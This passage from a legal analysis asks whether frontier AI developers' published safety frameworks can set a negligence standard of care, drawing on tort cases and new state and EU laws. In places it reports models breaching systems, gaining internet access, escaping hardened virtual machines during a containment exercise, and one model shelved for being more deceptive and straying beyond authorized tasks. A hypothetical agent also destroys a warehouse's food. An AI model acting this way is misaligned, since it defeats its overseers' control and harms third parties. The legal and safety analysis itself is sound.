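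The case against Google is weaker. Its framework called for new evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". That month Google updated its Deep Think system, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google first said its evaluations of the older model still applied, then said it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety document. Gallagher infers that people had been using an unannounced model for those seven days. This inference is plausible but not proved.

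A custom need not be universal, so a few departures would not rule one out. But these departures happened when following the rule might have delayed a product. Courts trust custom partly because companies follow it even when it is burdensome. If companies reinterpret a promise as soon as it becomes burdensome, the promise does not show that the precaution is practical.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with the present division between its own plans and its recommendations for the industry. It explained that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development when it is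 clearly in the lead with a highly capable model, or when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

Gallagher quotes another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on. A court looking for a custom would find METR's count of eight companies with conditions for halting development already out of date, because Anthropic's condition now depends largely on what its competitors do.

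### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is better evidence that companies will make real sacrifices for safety. On August 18 it announced that it was slowing model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained that its models had breached Hugging Face and that early evidence suggested a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. This is roughly what OpenAI's framework called for, since it requires safeguards during the development of a model at that threshold.

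In a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the company's frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had been more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

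OpenAI's published framework did not track misalignment as a category, so OpenAI seems to have done more than the framework required when it held back a model over alignment. A plaintiff who relied only on published frameworks could understate what careful developers do. One company's decision about one model does not establish a custom, but it shows that a developer can apply an alignment standard strict enough to stop a release, which makes it harder for competitors to claim that nobody could be expected to do so.

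### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic's reports on its own risks give outsiders more to examine than a framework does. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August 2026 report for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

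The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review shows that Anthropic kept its promise to publish a report and let outsiders criticize it, but not that the safeguards in the report were good enough.

Anthropic also reported lapses of its own, and Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. This disclosure is useful evidence of normal practice, because a company that calls missing monitoring a lapse implies that it usually monitors. Anthropic's framework requires it either to keep to the safeguards it has described or to report noteworthy deviations, so it can depart from its usual practice and still comply with the framework.

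Evidence about several companies at once is rare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from misaligned agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. xAI did not participate. Repeated studies of this kind could eventually give a plaintiff a record of what most of the industry actually does, which the frameworks cannot provide.

### A custom among a few rivals

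Neither the tug case nor the shower door case set a minimum number of companies needed to establish a custom. Suppose one of the five leading developers is the defendant, and three of the other four keep a human reviewer in charge of every change that an agent makes to its own training code. Three out of four is a clear majority, but the split would be even if one of the three dropped the practice.

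Even three companies can show that a precaution is practical, and a fourth company that competes with them for staff and customers will probably have heard of it. But three companies cannot supply the judgment of many people, which Fuchsberg also valued in a custom, and they reflect even less independent judgment if they copied one another. Their frameworks share an origin in METR's proposal and the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better than Anthropic's own and costs about the same or less.

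A custom among so few companies is therefore more useful to plaintiffs than to defendants. The plaintiff mainly needs to show that the precaution was known and feasible. The defendant wants the jury to infer that the usual practice was good enough, which is a weak inference when a handful of competitors set the practice for one another. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let all of them weaken their standards over time. If courts deferred to the resulting custom, the companies could lower their own legal standard of care.

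### Frameworks written with courts in mind

Companies know that a framework may become evidence. Kierans and colleagues recommend detailed safety documentation partly because it can reduce a company's liability. They cite research with judges, attorneys and insurers in the nuclear industry. A company that hopes for this benefit has a reason to describe its precautions favorably, but also to promise little, since a plaintiff may later compare its conduct with its promises.

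Gallagher says that Anthropic responded to California's frontier AI law by publishing a separate, thinner document that defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them, and that the company's detailed policy remained voluntary. If this is right, a court that read only the document written in response to the law would get a poor idea of what the company does.

A document still has some value as evidence if its author knew it might be used in litigation, but that knowledge should affect how much weight it gets. Courts have similarly trusted professional guidelines less when a society wrote them to protect its own members. A developer's statement that a safeguard is practical deserves some trust, because the developer knew that someone might use the statement to demand the safeguard. A statement that no developer can be expected to act alone is more convenient for its author,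 so a jury should want independent evidence before accepting it.

### Whether the frameworks assume too much confidence

A proven industry custom can still be too lax. Collman and colleagues argued in 2025 that the frameworks set too low a standard. They wrote in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with extreme risks from AI, though the series does not speak for the institute as a whole. They compared AI development to walking through a minefield. A careful person avoids the mines that a detector finds, tries to improve the detector, and allows for mines it cannot find. Most of the frameworks they reviewed attempted the first, a few made some effort at the second, and the third was largely missing.

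Collman and colleagues criticized companies for writing as if a model that had not reached a threshold in testing was certainly below it. A test shows only the least a model can do, and someone may get more out of it later. They also criticized Anthropic for leaving highly persuasive AI out of its commitments on the ground that it did not yet understand the danger well enough. They argue that a company in that position should estimate how large the danger might be, even if the estimate is a guess, and count it toward the total risk. They point to NASA, which frequently publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure along with the level at which it would halt.

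The best reply is that a framework is a way to make decisions in a field where no one can yet measure the main risk. A made-up probability may look rigorous without helping anyone decide, and without a record of past catastrophes, developers have little to check it against. Stelling and colleagues, who are critical of the frameworks, accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic now says that it cannot specify in advance which tests and safeguards will be needed, so it recommends that developers argue for the safety of each system and that outsiders judge the arguments. Its August 2026 risk report has sections on whether its list of threats is sufficient and whether its models have stronger hidden abilities, or recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

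This is a better answer to the complaint about unknown risks than to the complaint about numbers. A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, even if it hasn't written that level down, and the Hand formula requires a jury to consider it. The jury could decide, as Hand would have allowed, that the whole industry has lagged in estimating that risk.

### What a court could use now

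The frameworks are good evidence that frontier developers test their models for dangerous abilities, put safeguards on the models they release and protect the weights. A developer that released a highly capable model without any such testing would depart from custom. But showing this departure would help few people injured by a misaligned agent, because the custom mostly concerns weapons and cyberattacks. Such a plaintiff would have to show that the missing tests would have revealed the behavior that caused the harm.

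On alignment, the most promising evidence comes from organizations' responses to the incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing, and an exercise in which its strongest models attacked the containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, and OpenAI strengthened its defenses before it resumed training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed its own incidents partly to a failure of operational security and announced changes. AISI also tightened its controls. A plaintiff injured in December 2026 by a model that escaped from a poorly isolated test could cite all three responses as evidence of an emerging practice, but would still need evidence about Google, Meta and xAI. The three responses would be much weaker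 evidence in a case about a test in June 2026.

Monitoring agents inside the company may also be becoming a custom. Anthropic's August report describes automated monitoring of internal use and systems that block some actions. OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning the same month. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring carries a computing overhead of about 20 percent. A jury could use that figure to assess the burden of the precaution, and OpenAI's adoption of the monitoring shows that at least one developer considered the burden acceptable.

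The promises to halt development are too conditional and too recently changed to prove a custom. A plaintiff cannot yet rely on safety cases either. These are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said the company was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

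## A company's own framework as evidence for and against it

A company's safety framework can be evidence in a case against it, even if the framework proves nothing about the rest of the industry. A plaintiff can compare the dangers the company described and the precautions it planned with what it did. The hearsay rule, which limits the use of medical guidelines, doesn't prevent this, because under the Federal Rules of Evidence a party's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it.

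Suppose a developer publishes a framework in January, promising to spend two weeks trying to provoke each model into destructive actions before it works unattended on customers' computers, and not to release any model that fails. In June the company is behind schedule and releases an agent without running the test. In August the agent, while working for a trucking firm, gets into a warehouse's control system and switches off the freezers, spoiling $8 million worth of food. The warehouse owner has never dealt with the developer or read its framework. The owner could use the framework as evidence in several ways, but none would be enough alone.

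### Breaking an internal rule

Ruth Ann Wright slipped in a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart in Carmel, Indiana. The store's manual required employees to clean up spills at once and never leave them unattended. The trial judge told the jurors that they could consider breaches of the manual, and that its rules tended to show what Wal-Mart itself recognized as ordinary care. The jury awarded Wright $420,000 after a deduction for her own carelessness.

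In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had described Wal-Mart's manual to the jury as the company's view of ordinary care. Justice Boehm wrote that the jury could see the manual, but that its rules might go beyond ordinary care, since a store may want spills cleaned up quickly to look tidy or protect its merchandise. Even if the manual did record Wal-Mart's view of ordinary care, that view was irrelevant because the standard of care is objective. Boehm thought this rule useful because it lets companies adopt the best practices without turning them into legal requirements.

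The witnesses in Wright's case also disagreed about whether the manual applied outdoors. OpenAI and its critics similarly disagreed about whether OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Massachusetts courts also admit a company's safety rules without treating a violation as conclusive. According to the state's *Guide to Evidence Section 414. Industry and safety standards* (2025), a safety rule cannot create a duty, and it is admissible only if the harm is of the kind the rule was meant to prevent. The warehouse owner's evidence would meet that condition, because the skipped test was meant to catch destructive actions. A rule requiring tests for help with biological weapons would not be admissible in the owner's case.

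New York courts are stricter about treating a company's internal rules as evidence of negligence. During a performance at the Metropolitan Opera in December 2001, Estelle Gilson stepped into the aisle to let a man with Parkinson's disease return to his seat. He fell onto her and knocked her down four steps. Under the opera's internal guidelines, ushers with flashlights should have escorted latecomers when the lights were low. In *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (2005), the New York Court of Appeals held that the guidelines went beyond ordinary care, so breaking them could not be evidence of negligence. Judge G.B. Smith, dissenting, would have let a jury decide whether the staff had been careful enough.

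Two bus cases show how the New York rule works. In *Lesser v. Manhattan and Bronx Surface Transit Operating Authority*, an appeals court held that the jury should not have heard about rules requiring drivers to "make every effort" to clear snow from the steps and to "take every precaution" for safety. But in 2013 New York courts allowed evidence that a driver had broken a rule by not sounding his horn to warn a cyclist, because that rule required no more than the law already did.

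A developer that promised to take every precaution might therefore be better protected in New York than one that promised an ordinary test. The New York rule also requires the judge to know how much care the law demands before deciding whether a company's rule demands more, and in alignment cases the parties usually dispute how much care the law demands. The Indiana approach suits these cases better because the jury can hear about the broken promise along with a warning that the promise does not set the standard. The warehouse owner would still have to persuade the jury, probably through an expert, that a reasonable developer would have run the test.

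### Promises that others relied on

People who have no duty to help someone can acquire one by starting to help. Section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* makes them liable to the person they undertook to help, and section 324A extends this to third parties. The California Supreme Court's *Artiglio v. Corning Inc* (1998) sets out what a third party must prove under section 324A. The defendant must have undertaken a service for someone else that it should have recognized as necessary to protect third parties. It must have performed the service carelessly, and physical harm must have resulted. The plaintiff must also show one of the following:

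- the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- the defendant had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the third party;
- the harm happened because the other person or the third party relied on the undertaking.

The plaintiffs in *Artiglio* sued over silicone breast implants made by Dow Corning. Dow Chemical owned half of that company and had helped study silicone toxicity since the 1940s, before Dow Corning began selling implants in 1964. Justice Werdegar held that Dow Chemical could not have foreseen harm to implant patients when it did the research. She also quoted the rule that a defendant must have specifically undertaken the task it is accused of performing badly. On that reasoning, a developer's general statement that it cares about safety would create no duty, but a promise to run a particular test before release might.

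The developer could object that testing its own model is not a service to anyone else. The warehouse owner could reply that customers depend on the test because they cannot run an equivalent one themselves. Reliance would be harder to prove, since the owner had never heard of the promise. But section 324A also covers reliance by the person who received the service. If the trucking firm testified that it had skipped its own trial run because the developer promised a two-week test, the warehouse owner could base a claim on the trucking firm's reliance.

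A developer probably already owes strangers a duty not to injure them physically, so arguing that it assumed a duty through its own framework matters most where that ordinary duty is doubtful, as when a criminal misuses a model. The argument rarely helps with purely financial losses. Hurwitz and Lu describe a 2017 decision in litigation over Syngenta's corn, in which a federal court in Kansas rejected the argument that the company had assumed a duty by adopting an industry policy. In New York, reliance on a company's internal rules may also help get them admitted as evidence. An intermediate ruling in *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* excluded the opera's internal rules "at least" where nobody had relied on them to their detriment.

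### Knowledge and feasibility

Even where a court will not treat a company's breach of its own rule as evidence of negligence, the rule may help prove that the company knew of a danger. A man named Philip Morris fell from a top bunk with no guardrail at a New York shelter, became quadriplegic and died within months. The shelter's maintenance director testified that he and his staff knew sleeping in an unguarded top bunk was dangerous, and that they put rails on the bunks people were going to use.

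In *Slaughter v City of New York* (2020), the Appellate Division, First Department, repeated that breaking a policy stricter than reasonable care is not evidence of negligence. But it let the claim against the shelter continue because the testimony raised a question about what the shelter knew. It dismissed the claims against the shelter's parent company and the city because nothing showed that either had known about the bunk.

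A framework that lists destructive actions as a danger would also make it hard for the developer to call the warehouse accident unforeseeable. It may add little, since many developers have publicly discussed the danger. Evidence that the developer knew of problems with this particular agent would be more damaging. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Crawford v. ITW Food Equipment* (2020), in which a federal appeals court accepted reports of earlier accidents as relevant to what a manufacturer knew. In the invented case, the company skipped the test, so the owner could not show that it ignored a bad result. The owner would have to find other warnings, such as complaints from staff, or argue that the company chose not to find out.

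A framework is often better evidence that a precaution was feasible. Even a later industry standard can help show that a safer design was feasible, as in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), and a framework the company wrote before the accident is stronger evidence. A developer that had planned a two-week test could hardly claim that nobody knew how to run one. It could still argue that the test was not worth two weeks' delay, so the owner would have to prove that it was. A statement of ambition, such as OpenAI's about full safety cases, proves less because it does not show that the company could already do what it describes.

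### Misleading statements

A framework is also a public statement, and it may be misleading. Hurwitz and Lu describe *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), in which a federal judge in Maryland allowed an expert to testify that a company had promoted its compliance with industry standards without testing for it. The judge considered the testimony relevant to both negligence and breach of warranty.

The developer's promise in January was not a lie if the company meant to keep it. In general, a promise about future conduct is fraudulent only if the person making it does not intend to keep it. The owner would have a better claim if the company had falsely announced in June that it had tested the agent under its framework, because that statement would be about something that had already happened.

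Fraud normally also requires reliance, and the owner never read either statement. Section 311 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* partly solves this problem. It covers someone who carelessly gives false information to another person, if that person reasonably acts on it and physically endangers a third. If the trucking firm connected the agent to its systems because of the June announcement, the owner could sue under section 311. It would be much harder to show that a company had made a false statement if it had written only that it "may" run a test.

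### Whether the skipped test would have prevented the harm

A plaintiff using any of these routes must still prove causation, which depends on both what the test would have revealed and how the company would have responded.

Suppose the test had a 60 percent chance of exposing the behavior, and that after a bad result the company would have fixed or withheld the agent 70 percent of the time. The chance that the test would have prevented the accident is

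0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, or 42 percent,

so the owner loses. But the company had also promised not to release a model that failed. If the jurors use that promise to raise the second figure to 90 percent, the result is

0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, or 54 percent,

and the owner wins. The promise about what would happen after a failed test may therefore help the plaintiff more than the promise to run the test. To dispute the higher figure, the developer would have to argue that it might well have ignored its own framework.

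Some courts would not require this much precision. Ramakrishnan points to *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan considers this version of the rule unusually favorable to plaintiffs, but finds that courts are often lenient about causation when the evidence of breach is strong. If a company skipped a test it had described as necessary, that could be strong evidence of breach.

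### How a framework helps the defense

A developer that had run the test it promised in its framework would want the jury to see the framework. The document could show that the company had considered the danger before the accident, chosen a precaution and recorded its reasons. It could also counter hindsight bias by showing jurors how the risk looked at the time.

Early suits suggest that such records will be central to the defense. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had answered a claim over dangerous misaligned behavior by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions. In a suit over a teenager's suicide, for example, OpenAI cited its public safety scorecard as proof that GPT-4o had passed tests concerning users' mental health.

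But following one's own rules does not establish reasonable care, because the rules may be too lax. Boehm made this point in the Wal-Mart case, writing that the objective standard "swings both ways". The hearsay rule can also hurt a company that offers its own documents. To prove that it ran a test, the company will usually need a witness or a record kept in the ordinary course of business. A judge can exclude a record that looks untrustworthy, for instance because the company prepared it for a lawsuit.

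A framework may be more useful against punitive damages, which usually require something worse than carelessness, such as consciously disregarding a known danger. Hurwitz and Lu cite a 2015 case in which a federal court in Georgia rejected punitive damages against the maker of a forklift that met national safety standards. A developer's own framework is less independent than those standards, but a record of following it would still make conscious disregard harder to prove.

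### Later repairs and revised frameworks

A company often changes its rules after an accident, but under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use such a change to prove negligence if it would have made the injury less likely. Most states have similar rules. Without them, companies might avoid making safety changes for fear of creating evidence against themselves. A later change is also weak evidence of earlier fault, since a careful company may learn from an accident it could not have expected. A judge can still admit the evidence for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or, if the defendant disputes it, proving that a precaution was feasible.

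Suppose the developer revises its framework in September so that nobody can release an agent until an outside evaluator confirms that the team has run the test. Courts generally treat a change of policy as a remedial measure, so the warehouse owner could not use the revision to prove that the company was negligent in June. But if the developer told the jury that outside confirmation was impossible, the owner could use the revision to contradict that claim.

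Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury in the case, so someone injured in November could use the September revision as evidence. Likewise, a plaintiff injured in December 2026 could use the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI made after that summer's incidents.

Rule 407 would not protect a company that weakened its framework. If the developer deleted the testing promise in September, the deletion would not be a remedial measure, because making it earlier would not have made the August accident less likely. A judge might still exclude evidence of the deletion as irrelevant or unfairly prejudicial, since it does little to show what was reasonable in June.

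Accident reports are harder to classify. Many courts admit a company's investigation of what went wrong and exclude only the changes that followed, though others disagree. Anthropic's public accounts of its 2026 incidents contained both an investigation and a list of precautions that might have prevented the incidents, so a judge would have to decide which passages a jury could read.

### Whether liability discourages companies from looking

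Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. An investigation may produce evidence that a model can cause a particular harm and that the company knew this, which exposes the company to punitive damages. Makers of chemicals and cars face the same problem, but regulators can require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan considers the problem especially serious for frontier AI, where regulation is weak and society relies heavily on developers to find the risks of their own models.

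Kierans and colleagues take the opposite view, recommending thorough documentation as a way to reduce liability. The nuclear industry research they rely on found that such documentation can also improve access to insurance and financing. But their account of the 2011 Fukushima disaster gives some support to Ramakrishnan. They cite a study of pre-accident Japanese nuclear governance that found a pattern of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance.

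Both arguments can be right, depending on whether the company acts on what it finds. Suppose an accident causes $10 million of harm. A developer that never investigated the risk loses half of such cases and expects to pay $5 million. One that investigated and fixed what it found loses 30 percent and expects to pay $3 million. One that investigated and did nothing loses 80 percent, and punitive damages raise the award to $30 million, so it expects to pay $24 million. These figures are invented. If p is the chance that the company will do nothing about what it finds, investigating increases its expected payment when

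3(1 − p) + 24p > 5,

which means when p is more than about 9.5 percent. The calculation leaves out the accidents that an investigation would prevent, which are a further reason to investigate. Even so, documentation is most attractive to a company that expects to be able to fix the problems it discovers. For alignment problems that nobody knows how to fix, Ramakrishnan's worry is more convincing.

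Strict liability would not remove this incentive. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download a model. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy for a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model was used. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, they may be able to prove it from the developer's logs. Developers thus have a reason to allow downloads, the more dangerous option, under both strict liability and negligence, but under negligence a jury may also find that choice negligent. Negligence also lets a company's general counsel tell executives that good testing offers some legal protection.

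Courts have worried about similar effects in other fields. Carr Maloney's *What Duty of Care Is Owed by a Hotel* describes a New York case over a hotel guest's suicide. Staff had spoken to the guest, called 911 and gone to the police station next door. The state's highest court held that they had done what they undertook to do, and warned that a broader duty would discourage hotels from helping. In a case against the drug maker Gilead, the California Supreme Court (2026) was concerned about second-guessing a company's decisions on when to pursue alternative drugs while early evidence of their safety and effectiveness was uncertain. A developer might make the same argument about an experimental alignment method. But it was conceded that Gilead's existing drug was not defective, and that may not be a fair assumption about an agent that destroys property.

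Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that injure someone and either failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm or did not employ independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if their company had omitted a safety measure that a comparable developer used. These penalties would make it more expensive for developers not to look for harms, but Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough and concludes that independent reviewers need legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

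### What lawyers advise

Och (2026), a litigator at Hogan Lovells, warns in *Negligence & AI* that a plaintiff may present a company's ambitious public statements as a duty it set for itself and then failed to meet. She still recommends written safety policies, but ones that are realistic, vary with the level of risk and match what the company can show it does. She also advises keeping records of model versions, human reviews and incident responses, because these may help resolve disputes about causation early.

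In *Internal Policies the Manage Risk Without Raising Standards of Care*, defense lawyers writing for the legal network USLAW expect plaintiffs' experts to present a company's internal policy as the standard of care at trial, and advise defense lawyers to limit that use. They cite *Mayo v. Publix* (1997), in which a man who fell from a supermarket scale wanted the jury to see the store's procedures manual. A Florida appeals court held that such policies are admissible if relevant, but that the company is entitled to have the jury told that its own rules do not set the legal standard.

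A frontier developer following Och's advice could replace "we will test every agent" with a promise to test agents that have certain kinds of access, and assign someone to confirm each test before release. Vague wording may also reduce the risk of a broken promise, but it leaves a careful company with less evidence of its care to show a jury. Where a statute requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, the company may have less freedom to use vague wording.

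## Statutes that define or limit the duty of care

A statute can change what a court has to decide about a developer's care. It can define reasonable care or list what a jury should consider. It can require a specific precaution, so that omitting it counts as negligence. It can create a safe harbor, which protects developers that meet stated conditions. A federal statute can also override state law, including the negligence law that most claims would depend on. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had all adopted rules on frontier AI safety, but none of these rules settles how much care a developer owes to someone its model injures.

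### When breaking a statute is negligence

Negligence per se is the rule that breaking a safety statute can itself establish breach. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit an unlit buggy at night and killed the buggy's driver. New York law required lights, and the state's highest court held that driving without them was negligence. The jurors could not excuse the violation, because the legislature had already decided what reasonable care required.

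The rule applies only if the legislature meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred, as Hurwitz and Lu explain. Courts also excuse some violations. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), two pedestrians violated a statute by walking on the wrong side of a highway to avoid much heavier traffic on the other side. The New York court held that this was not automatically negligent. The violation must also be relevant to whether the defendant was careless. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a man who practiced medicine without a license injured a patient, but the court refused to let jurors infer negligence from the missing license, since an unlicensed practitioner may still treat a patient carefully.

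States differ on how far violating a statute proves negligence. In California, a violation creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut. Hurwitz and Lu find that courts readily adopt specific commands, such as building codes or bans on serving alcohol to drunk customers, as the standard of care. Violating a general command to keep a workplace safe, by contrast, is usually only evidence of negligence.

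Obeying a statute rarely protects a defendant from liability for negligence. Legislators write rules in advance for ordinary conditions, so a driver who stays under the speed limit on an icy road can still be negligent. Compliance is therefore a minimum unless the statute expressly makes it a defense. Hurwitz and Lu suspect that many AI companies calling for official standards hope that compliance will protect them from liability, and warn that it usually will not.

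### California's vetoed definition

In 2024, California nearly enacted a standard of care for frontier AI. The bill, SB 1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. An early version referred developers to "covered guidance", which included the safety practices of companies with comparable models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analysis. This would have written industry custom into the statute. The final version instead required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* calls reasonable care "the default standard in common law".

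The final bill listed four considerations for judging that care, none of them conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risks.

A jury could already consider most of this in an ordinary negligence case. The list would have helped most on the second point, because New York's courts, for example, exclude evidence that a company broke an internal rule stricter than ordinary care. But the list would not have specified how good a protocol had to be, or what to do when experts disagree about a safeguard.

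More significantly, the bill would have let the state attorney general sue over imminent threats to public safety as well as actual harm (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). In a private negligence case, the plaintiff can sue only after someone has been hurt.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) objected to the bill's scope, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. The veto left developers with the duty of reasonable care they already had under the common law.

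### Three state laws on safety frameworks

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It imposes no general duty of reasonable care but, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A large frontier developer is a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must describe how the company handles ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the security of model weights.

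The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Some of its provisions deal directly with alignment. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk.

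SB 53 sets no minimum quality for any of this. A developer must describe its approach, and can change it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a policy researcher, considers this flexibility arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best methods. Gallagher replies that the companies end up writing the standards by which the state judges them.

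New York took a similar path. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law and signed the final version in March 2026. One important difference, noted in Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026), is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make further rules.

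Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies yearly independent audits as the law's most significant addition.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
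| Maximum penalty for breaking one's own framework | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Who can seek that penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### Whether an injured person can use these laws

None of the three laws gives injured people a new right to sue. But California's law expressly preserves existing rights and remedies, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final RAISE Act, has the same provision. A developer therefore cannot argue that complying with either statute replaces its duty of reasonable care.

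Suppose the developer in the freezer example is a large frontier developer in California, and the two-week test it skipped was part of the framework that SB 53 required. Skipping the test violated the statute, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The warehouse owner, who lost $8 million of food, would want to argue that the violation was negligence per se.

That argument would probably fail. SB 53 is about catastrophes, and the owner's loss is far below $1 billion. The statute also requires developers only to follow their own frameworks, which may promise more than reasonable care requires, so the legislature never decided that careful developers run this test. A victim of a catastrophe would have a better argument about the law's purpose, but would still face the objection that the company had chosen the rule. A court would more likely admit the violation as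 evidence and let the jury decide whether the company breached its duty.

SB 53 may help plaintiffs through the records it creates. A large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new frontier model. If it redacts a published document, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The legislature also found that the major developers had established frameworks "as an industry best practice". A plaintiff could cite this as evidence that publishing frameworks is customary, though the finding does not identify which safeguards are customary. In another finding, the legislature stated that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. SB 53 does not define due care, so courts will have to define it.

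### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers for breaching the Act's duties in August 2026.

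The Code is more specific about alignment than the American statutes. Signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control. They choose what level of risk they will accept, but they must define it in advance, a step that Collman and colleagues found missing from companies' own frameworks.

Following the Code does not protect a company from a negligence claim. Under the AI Act, a company that follows formally adopted European standards is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements, but that presumption does not extend to claims for compensation. A European directive covers product liability, but for other claims injured people mostly have to rely on national law. Germany has a rule much like negligence per se, under which someone who breaks a law meant to protect others must pay for the resulting harm. To apply that rule to the AI Act, a German court would have to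 decide whether the Act's duties are meant to protect individuals or only the public at large.

An American plaintiff could cite the Code as evidence that a signatory considered a precaution practical. Breaking a European rule would prove less. Hurwitz and Lu compare a company that ignores the European standards but follows equivalent ones elsewhere to a trained doctor without a license.

### Certification in return for protection

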